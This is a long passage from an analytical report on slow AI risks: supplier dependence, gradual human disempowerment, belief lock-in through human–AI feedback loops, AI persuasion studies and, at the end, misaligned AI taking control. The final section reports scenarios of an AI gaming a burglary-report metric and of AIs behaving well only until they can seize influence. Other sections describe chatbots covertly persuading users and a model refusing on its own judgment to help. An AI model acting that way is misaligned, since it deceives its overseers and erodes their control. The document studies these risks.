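The dispute suggests that a powerful state can escape early dependence on one supplier with tolerable disruption, even during a war, though conditions here were favourable. The department had used Claude for only about two years, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take over. It also still used AI in fairly limited ways. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect AI to an inbox, could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. An army that had relied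 on agents for twenty years would have much more to replace.

The department also replaced Anthropic's models with other companies' models rather than trying to work without AI, so the switch tested only its dependence on Anthropic.

### What it would cost to stay independent

Michael said the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Using several suppliers means paying to connect, test and secure each one, and each gets less experience of the customer's work. But it greatly weakens any one supplier's threat to raise prices or withdraw.

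A second supplier gives a customer less protection if both suppliers depend on the same company. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing the customer in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If both also rely on the same cloud company, which has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2%.

AI developers rely on many of the same companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the computing power, and chip design and manufacturing are even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Under US government guidelines issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of the firms' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800.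 Nvidia's share alone contributes 6,889. A government could therefore buy from four AI developers and still depend on Nvidia's chip designs and on factories in Taiwan.

An open-weight model offers better protection against withdrawal, because a customer can keep running its downloaded copy whatever the maker decides. The customer can also retrain the model to gain some control over its values. But the customer has to pay for its own chips and engineers, and open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which a Western defence ministry would find hard to accept. An open model might be most useful as a tested backup that could do the essential work adequately for a few months.

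Only human staff can protect an institution against a failure of AI in general, and they are expensive. If the benefits agency kept 1,000 caseworkers instead of 200, it could return to full strength in ten months, and the backlog would peak at 275,000 claims instead of 855,000. At $60,000 each, the extra 800 caseworkers would cost $48 million a year. If the agency needed them once in 50 years, it would pay about $4,100 for each claimant kept out of the backlog. A finance ministry would be tempted to cut these jobs long before they were needed.

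The expense is easier to justify if the retained staff do something useful, such as deciding a sample of cases themselves and comparing the results with the AI's. This would keep them in practice and might expose a bias in the model. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

A cheaper option is to rehearse shutdowns. Netflix has long used software that randomly switches off some of its servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that keep working when servers fail. If the agency turned off its AI on four working days a year, it would delay at most about 1.6% of claims, and it would learn which other systems depended on the AI. But a one-day rehearsal would not show how staff would cope in the second month of a shutdown. An army could also hardly switch off its AI during a war to test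 whether it could fight without it.

An institution that pays for these precautions will be slower or more expensive than rivals that don't. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every bank or hospital to show that it could run for a month without its main AI system, much as banks must already hold capital against losses. Armies would still face the disadvantage, because no regulator could impose the same rule on a foreign army.

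## Loss of human influence that nobody plans

An institution that keeps people in important jobs may fall behind rivals that replace them with AI. If every company and government is under this pressure, people could lose most of their influence without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the loss could be permanent and might even end in human extinction. Their argument has five main premises:

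1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, largely because they needed people to work, buy, fight and make decisions.
2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that decline to make the substitution will lose out to those that make it.
4. Systems that no longer need people will drift away from their interests.
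5. People will be unable to reverse the drift, because they will have lost the means to act.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about workers, but they expect rulers and owners to stay in control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers and owners could lose control too. In their account, the AI systems do what companies and governments ask, and need not deceive anyone or seek power.

In this scenario, competition drives the loss of human influence, as an intelligence explosion does in the standard argument, and the scenario fits slow progress better. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors says the paper is about a long period of technological unemployment and accepts that evidence of faster change would be a good objection to it.

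### An insurer that automates

Suppose an insurer employs 10,000 people on salaries of $80,000. It replaces 9,000 of them with AI that costs $120 million a year, saving $600 million a year. It cuts its prices, and other insurers have to automate too or lose their customers.

Managers lose influence next. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a board changes direction against its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. After this had happened a few times, the directors would still have the right to overrule the AI but would seldom use it. The former employees also lose influence as customers, because they have less to spend and so fewer businesses try to please them.

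The insurer kept its last 1,000 employees mainly because the law requires a person to review every rejected claim. It would like to change that law, and spending 1% of its savings on lobbying and advertising would put $6 million a year toward doing so. If the 9,000 employees used to pay 1% of their salaries to a union, the union has lost $7.2 million a year.

The government has its own reasons to agree. It can no longer tax the lost salaries, so it relies more on company profits, much like an oil state. Its officials may also use AI to run public services, and 80,000 Hours suggests they could come to understand these systems too poorly to change them. As AI replaces officials, the state loses people who might refuse an order.

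Public opinion could move in the same direction. Media companies might use AI to make ever more absorbing content, and 80,000 Hours thinks this could develop from entertainment into political persuasion. But some people would change their minds sincerely. If the AI settles claims within minutes and makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, customers can reasonably see human review as a waste of their money.

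Parliament repeals the law and the insurer dismisses its reviewers, which leaves it more money for its next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this feedback loop. People might use the law to protect their jobs, and public opinion to protect the law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on influencing both.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loop starts with culture, because people govern the state and the economy by values they get from their culture. If that is right, protecting jobs would not be enough. As evidence, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already shifted elections, but its only source for this is from 2014, which is too early to settle the matter. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) puts more of the blame on short-sighted policy.

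Employers that keep their workers do not always lose to competitors that automate. In 2025 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States won a six-year contract that bars fully automated terminals. Ports in China are far more automated, but they do not compete to unload cargo bound for New York. The third premise is therefore strongest where customers or investors can easily go elsewhere, and for armies, which may have to fight an automated enemy. It is weaker for local services, and for governments that face no serious threat from abroad. Jedlička (2026) objects more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse.

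### Slow loss and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to catastrophe. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken a society over time until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

She sets her example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI-generated fakes have ruined public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

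A decline in a society's ability to recover from shocks can greatly reduce its chance of surviving, even if the shocks get no worse. Suppose a serious shock arrives every ten years. If a society has a 99% chance of recovering from each one, it has about a 90% chance of getting through a century. If its chance of recovering from each shock drops to 90%, its chance of getting through the century drops to about 35%.

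Gradual disempowerment requires no shock and could happen in a peaceful country that grows richer every year. Precautions against one danger may do nothing about the other. Spare electrical transformers would help a country survive Kasirzadeh's cyberattack, but they would not give its citizens more say over an economy run by AI. Researchers sometimes merge the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as damage that builds up until a critical event, but illustrates it with a chain of events in which AI displaces workers and people lose their autonomy.

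Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from Covid. Her scenario also leaves nobody in control, so it describes ruin more than lasting rule by anyone.

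### Why wouldn't aligned AI warn people?

The hardest objection to answer in response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is that AI systems that did what their users wanted should warn them when they were about to lose control and help them avoid it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the discussion of the paper. He expects people to ask their AI where different ways of running a company or a country would lead, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. Shareholders, directors and voters all want to keep their power. They would not have to cooperate, because each could follow good advice out of self-interest. If a few organisations escaped human control, everyone else could restrain them through the courts.

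One author acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed this. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter raises a related objection, arguing that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve exactly this kind of problem.

One reply is that good advice to each user can be bad for all of them. Suppose each of ten insurers can gain $20 million a year for its owners by automating, but the resulting unemployment and unrest cost the owners of every insurer, including its own, $5 million a year. An honest assistant would tell each insurer to automate, because doing so leaves its owners $15 million a year better off whatever the others do. If all ten take the advice, the owners of each end up $30 million a year worse off than if none had automated.

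AI might help the insurers out of this trap by negotiating an agreement and checking that everyone kept it. But all of them would have to join. If only five did, each of the five would lose $25 million, while those outside would lose only $5 million, so every member would be tempted to leave. One of the authors thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is too hard, people might fall into the trap even though they understand it.

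Another author imagines two rival groups, each made up of people and AI. The people in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Those in group B add the condition that they must stay in charge. He predicts that A will win, but that its people will no longer be in charge. Greenblatt asked why both groups could not survive, and thinks he and the author disagree mainly about whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or continually.

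That difference matters enormously in the long run. Suppose the groups start with equal resources and A's grow by 10% a year.

| Cost to B of keeping people in charge | B's share after 100 years | B's share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its resources, once | 47% | 47% |
| One percentage point of growth every year | 29% | 1% |

If B's board took a week to approve what a rival's AI decides in seconds, B would be at a continuing disadvantage. But B's people need not approve everything. Greenblatt sees no harm in letting AI make the decisions as long as people decide how to spend the profits. This would reduce the disadvantage greatly, though it would leave the owners dependent on AI.

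Some users may not want good advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it out of nothing. A minister may want a quiet year and also want his country to be well governed in 2060. If he can't have both, an assistant that gives him the quiet year is still doing what he wants. An assistant that insisted on putting 2060 first might be wiser, but the minister would already have lost some control to it.

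A commenter answered Byrnes with an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that people who ignore their AI's advice will lose influence to those who take it, but that this loss happens only once. If 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold without disappearing. Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everyone to act sensibly. If half the relevant decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. Christiano's scenario would also leave 99% of people without influence.

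Much AI will also have no single user, because companies and governments deploy most of it and several people may nominally be in charge of each system. In one imagined scenario, a government has a slightly superhuman AGI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others about domestic interests, so they give it muddled instructions that rival factions keep trying to edit. The AGI ends up serving the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses their place. In another scenario, someone asks an AI how to avoid disempowerment and learns that the government needs massive reform. The AI then declines to help because destabilising the government would be illegal.

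Greenblatt expects people to remain explicitly in control of nearly all organisations, because whoever runs one now would be foolish to hand it over to an AI with its own mission. The author who imagined the unhelpful AI doubts that leaders have that much freedom even today. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they appear to direct. Greenblatt did agree that if infighting led people to align an AI with some arbitrary target, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

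Greenblatt's objection is therefore quite strong for a company with one controlling shareholder who knows what he wants and can act on it, but much weaker for a government whose goals come from decades of compromise between people who disagree. Even where it holds, the people protected are mainly those who already have power. Greenblatt does not think a typical person should find his view reassuring.

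### How owners might lose out too

Another commenter thought power would probably become concentrated in a few people, since the profits of AI-run companies have to go to someone. He asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and neither shareholders nor dictators ended up in control.

Legal rights for AI might supply the missing step, because AI systems that could own shares and vote could lawfully outbid and outvote people. The author who replied to this commenter expected rights for AI to be the most important of the issues he had raised, and the first on which his assumptions would break down. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that opinion might change if the resources that support one person could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior. Spending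 those resources on the person could then start to look irresponsible.

All this is speculative. People who stood to lose their property would have strong reason to resist, and another participant in the discussion expects AI rights to remain limited by default. But without a step like this, the argument supports rule by a small class of owners better than the loss of all human control.

Whoever ended up in control could probably afford to keep people alive, since Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost only about 1% of today's world output. But they might not choose to pay for it, just as rulers who no longer need workers might not.

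### Whether the outcome would be lock-in

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. This looks like the opposite of lock-in, since there is no ruler and whatever wins in one century may lose in the next. But Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had worried that such evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating what people value.

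Lock-in requires only that some feature of the world persists, and that feature could be people's lack of power. Farmers have displaced foragers from nearly all the world's good land. Farming societies have since changed their religions, governments and technology many times, but the foragers have never got the land back. Similarly, AI-run institutions might keep changing their goals without ever returning control to people.

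Sienicki and Sienicki argue that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Constantly changing values make the second condition harder to meet, because later AI systems might decide to give people their influence back. A 1% chance of this per century would add up to a 63% chance over 10,000 years. But the chance might be close to zero if giving people power always made an institution less competitive, and it would be zero if humans went extinct.

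Assadi suggests that a world government, strong coordination between many countries, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each, in principle, stop the competition. Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill think much the same conditions could make values permanent, so a world that escaped unplanned drift this way might get value lock-in instead.

### Attempts to measure the process

People who take this danger seriously have little to base a probability on. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the Duvenaud interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and notes that some might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI managing a happy society.

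Most measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The colleagues included Douglas and Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over actions that ought to reflect their values.

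The most common severe problem was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written for them. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

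Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to the average conversation. A developer that trains its AI to please users might therefore make the problem worse and take customers from a more careful developer. This is modest evidence that competition can work against people's long-term interests, though some users may like to defer to someone else. Risky conversations also seemed to become more common in user ratings and feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

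None of this measures people's influence over institutions. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote, and consumer chats would not show that an insurer had replaced 9,000 employees with AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between personal reliance on AI and the loss of institutional influence, though their study did not test it. Before AI outcompetes people, people working with AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the work of these teams reflects the AI's slant more than the people's values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

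Formal models have not got much further. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines an index of human economic power that stays fairly high while AI complements human workers, then falls exponentially as AI replaces them. The fall follows from the assumption that AI eventually replaces workers, so the model cannot show whether that will happen. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence. They present it as shorthand, and it does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a world where everyone has moderate influence, or one where half the population has none.

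*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military AI the concept still needs a formal framework, and suggests that studies following people or systems over many years might detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive. A regulator could start with a simple measure, such as how often the insurer's directors overrule their AI. But a yearly decline could mean either that the directors had lost control or that the AI had become better at its job.

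### Proposed safeguards

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues stress that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Their proposals include tracking the influence of people and AI over the economy, culture and politics, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and strengthening democratic institutions.

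Human oversight can easily become a formality. If an insurer has one employee review 1,000 of its AI's claim rejections in an eight-hour day, he has less than 30 seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them. A useful rule would have to set a minimum review time and protect reviewers who disagree with the AI. That would raise costs, so the rule would work best in markets that foreign competitors could not enter.

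A tax could slow the insurer down and support the people it dismissed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and that they pass the law before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that relied on this tax would want companies to use more AI. The tax would preserve people's influence only if voters still controlled how the government spent the revenue.

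Kulveit and colleagues also want developers to build AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. These delegates would be the aligned assistants in Greenblatt's objection, and they would face the same difficulties with collective action and conflicting interests. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or ways to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values, though so far the term describes the problem more than a method for solving it.

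Most of these measures have to come early, because people need power to get them adopted and to keep them. The American dockworkers won their protection after a three-day strike that closed ports from Maine to Texas. Their contract expires in 2030, and they will be able to defend that protection only while the ports still depend on their labor.

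## Values narrowed by feedback between people and AI models

Most safeguards against a gradual loss of influence depend on people noticing that things are going badly and wanting to change them. AI might also weaken people's ability to do either. If hundreds of millions of people take advice from a few models, and developers train the next models on what those people write, views that are common now could become more common and harder to question, while rival ideas lose ground. Nobody would have to plan this, and it needs no better AI than today's. It also doesn't depend on a leader outclassing rival powers, as the standard argument does.

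### How the loop works

1. A developer trains a model on what people have written and on which answers they prefer.
2. People ask the model for advice, and some of them adopt its views.
3. They repeat those views in their own writing and when they rate the model's answers.
4. The developer trains the next model on this material, as if it were independent evidence of what people think.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that are very hard to change with contrary evidence. Filtering AI-written text out of the training data would not prevent this, because people wrote the material in step 3. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes the same point by contrasting the loop with model collapse, in which models deteriorate because developers train them on other models' output.

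The problem comes from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three people want to know how late their bus usually runs, and the true average is 5 minutes. Each of them times one bus a day and tells a model what they believe and how sure they are. The model combines their beliefs, and the next day each person combines its answer with their own timings, not realising that the answer already includes what they told it. On the first day the buses happen to be 6, 8 and 10 minutes late, an average of 8. After that, the buses they time average exactly 5.

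The result depends on trust. With trust of 0.5, a person gives the evidence behind the model's answer half the weight of their own, and the model discounts what each person tells it in the same way. A simplified version of Qiu and colleagues' model gives these results after 100 days, when the three have timed 300 buses between them:

| Trust in each direction | 3 × trust × trust | Group's estimate | Timings that would justify each person's confidence |
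|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.03 minutes | 388 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 5.22 minutes | About 370,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 minutes | About 4 × 10^47 |

With trust of 0.5, old evidence loses a quarter of its weight each time it passes through the loop, so its influence fades and new timings correct the bad start. With trust of 0.6, old evidence gains 8% in weight each time, so the first day's timings outweigh those of any later day, and the estimate would still be 5.22 after a thousand days. With full trust, the first day permanently keeps two thirds of the total weight.

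For one model and N − 1 people, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the truth if

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Here λ1 is the weight the model gives each person's belief, and λ2 is the weight each person gives the model's. If the left-hand side is 1 or below, the group always reaches the right answer eventually. In simulations with the left-hand side at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong answer.

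With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. The threshold is this low because the model adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ2 > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the model more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also leave out conversations between people, and note that fact-checking and sources of AI ability other than human opinion could pull the group back towards the truth.

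Keeping track of where evidence came from would help. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use a record of each report's origin. After eight retellings, these models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models without the training. Someone had to supply the record, though, and a chatbot usually can't tell which of its user's opinions came from an earlier chatbot.

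### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people discussing topics from r/changemyview, the forum in the Zurich persuasion experiment. It also played an expert whom the 100 consulted, but who got its views from them. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, opinion was divided at first on whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, with an average near 0.5, but it ended around 0.9.

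This simulation is weak evidence about people, because one model played everybody and the simulated people saw no new evidence. Groups that include real people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better.

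Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, kept those about morality, politics or religion, and scored their diversity from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). If the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test.

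Their other results are less clear. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not. The study also covered only three version changes, and Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might have led people to use the chatbot for different tasks.

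The score also measures which topics people discuss more than what they think about them. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention mostly the same concepts. Lower diversity could therefore mean that users raised fewer moral subjects, not that they agreed more.

### Less diversity, stable error and fixed values

People's views can become more alike without becoming wrong or permanent. Doctors once disagreed about whether smoking caused lung cancer, and they now agree because the evidence convinced them. A stable error is a false belief that people keep despite good evidence against it. Fixed values are aims that people have stopped revising. People can have fixed values without sharing them, as in a country divided between two religions that never gain or lose a convert.

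Most of the evidence concerns diversity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews research in which writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another. People who used ChatGPT to generate ideas also came up with less distinct ones. But similarity among short stories is weak evidence that people's views about justice would become similar. The claim that false beliefs can become stable rests mainly on Qiu and colleagues' theorem, since their chat data do not show whether users believed anything false.

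For fixed values there is so far only theory. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based partly on how the user used to be, and its influence pulls the user back towards that picture. Changing circumstances meanwhile pull the user towards new values. If circumstances change steadily, and leaving aside friends and random exploration, their equations imply that a person's values trail behind by

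(v / w) × (1 + s / u)

Here *v* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how fast people learn from experience, *s* is the strength of the assistant's influence and *u* is how fast it updates its picture of the user. If someone's values would lag ten years behind circumstances without an assistant, and *s* is twice *u*, they will lag thirty years behind with one. Their values will still change as fast as circumstances do. If the assistant stopped updating, the lag would grow every year.

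Tomašev and colleagues warn against assistants whose influence never adapts. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree, though both have lost touch with the world around them. Such assistants would tie each user to their own past values, so people's values could stop changing while still differing from one another.

### Persuasion on purpose

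Someone who controlled the models could also use them to spread or protect particular views. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that this could matter well before AGI, because AI can be good at persuasion without matching people at everything else. He expected ideologies to use such tools to win converts and strengthen their members' faith. The largest ideologies would have the most money and data to improve their tools, so the world might end up with fewer and stronger ideologies, each with fewer breakaway groups.

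Keeping members could matter more than recruiting new ones. If a movement retains 80% of each generation's children, about a third of its members' descendants will still belong after five generations. If it retains 95%, more than three quarters will. Kokotajlo called his argument speculation. He thought the tools would probably improve slowly and that defences would improve too, so public reasoning would become somewhat worse but would not be ruined.

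In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive AI is by having 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the model argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

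Fine-tuning and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by training a second model to choose the small model's most convincing replies. Persuasive AI may therefore be hard for any one group to monopolise.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, apparently because it could make so many factual claims so quickly. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers contacted participants from this and related experiments again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect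 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

All these participants had agreed to a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use, giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some users' chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

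The secret campaign had few chances to work. Four in ten of its targets never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Those whose earlier conversations had given the chatbot more openings to raise the subject heard more of the arguments, but did not change their minds more. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company might do better by training a model to persuade, since Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions and told it to be discreet. But it should have been fairly easy to persuade people about basic income, because few Americans have firm views on it.

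Persuasion has to be repeated because its effects fade. If a conversation shifted opinion by 10 points and 40% of the shift remained after each month, less than half a point would be left after four months. Monthly conversations would eventually keep the shift between about 7 and 17 points, provided each worked as well as the first. Persuasion could therefore help entrench an ideology for as long as its supporters controlled the models people used, but for the ideology to last for ages, they would need some other way to secure that control. The experiments may understate the effect on children who grow up with a model, because those children would have no earlier opinion to return to.

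### Who decides what models say

China regulates the views that models express. Since August 2023, generative AI services for the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden matters, but no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. So the government wants models to discuss politics within the official line instead of refusing all political questions.

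These rules could shape opinion for as long as the Communist Party enforces them. They do not lock in the Party's own values, which have changed a great deal since Mao. The rules may also affect people abroad who use Chinese open models, though developers can retrain those models to answer differently.

Democratic governments have influence too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and his order named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to exclude. The order covers only government purchases, but a company may not want to train a separate model for one customer.

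Western developers mostly choose their models' values themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies want their models to treat contested political questions even-handedly by default. Anthropic also recognises in its constitution that an AI talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views. Publishing these documents lets outsiders criticise the values and check whether the models follow them. But users have no vote on the contents, and either company can rewrite its document at any time.

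Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Clumsy use of this power would be obvious. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Individual users might not notice a subtler slant, but Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect it by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers.

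### Competing models and better arguments

People who dislike one model's views can switch to another. In an experiment reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. Such switching makes a single worldwide consensus less likely, but it could create several feedback loops, each confirming what its users already believe.

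To test whether feedback would make models diverge, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings. In each pair, one model learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The two then chose different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model family. Real audiences are probably much less divided, and gentler training produced differences of only 3% to 4%.

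In a smaller test, Törnberg and colleagues reduced the disagreement from 32% to 4% by training both models on feedback from the whole population. But everyone would then be teaching and consulting what is in effect the same model, which is the arrangement that worries Qiu and colleagues. A developer that reduces one danger this way increases the other, unless it also finds a way to avoid counting its own influence as new evidence.

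AI might also make people more willing to reconsider their views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Cheap and persuasive AI could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents. It could also introduce people to moral arguments they would otherwise never have come across.

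In 1750 few Europeans wanted to abolish slavery. An AI model that gave everyone the average opinion of the time would have made the abolitionists' task harder, while one that explained the best arguments against slavery to anyone who asked could have made it much easier. Today's models can do either, depending on how developers train them and what users ask for. But developers have a commercial reason to please users, and people who want a model to agree with them seldom ask for the best case against their own view.

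## Misaligned AI taking control without a sudden jump in ability

An AI trained to win people's approval might also learn that behaving well is a way to gain influence, and stop behaving well once it had enough. In the standard argument, a misaligned AI can take control because an intelligence explosion has made it far more capable than everyone else. Without one, many AI systems of roughly human ability would have to take control together, using positions that people had given them.

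### Chasing targets and seeking influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a slow failure and a sudden one. The slow failure comes from training AI on goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report 80% of them. A police AI trained to reduce reported burglaries could prevent 100 burglaries, which would cut reports from 800 to 720. Or it could make reporting so tiresome that only 60% of victims bothered, which would cut reports to 600 without preventing any burglaries.

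People would notice this trick and change the target. Christiano expects such repairs to work until the systems become too complicated for people to follow. AI would then have to make the repairs too, again by pursuing something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence, but in their account it can happen even if AI does exactly what its users ask.

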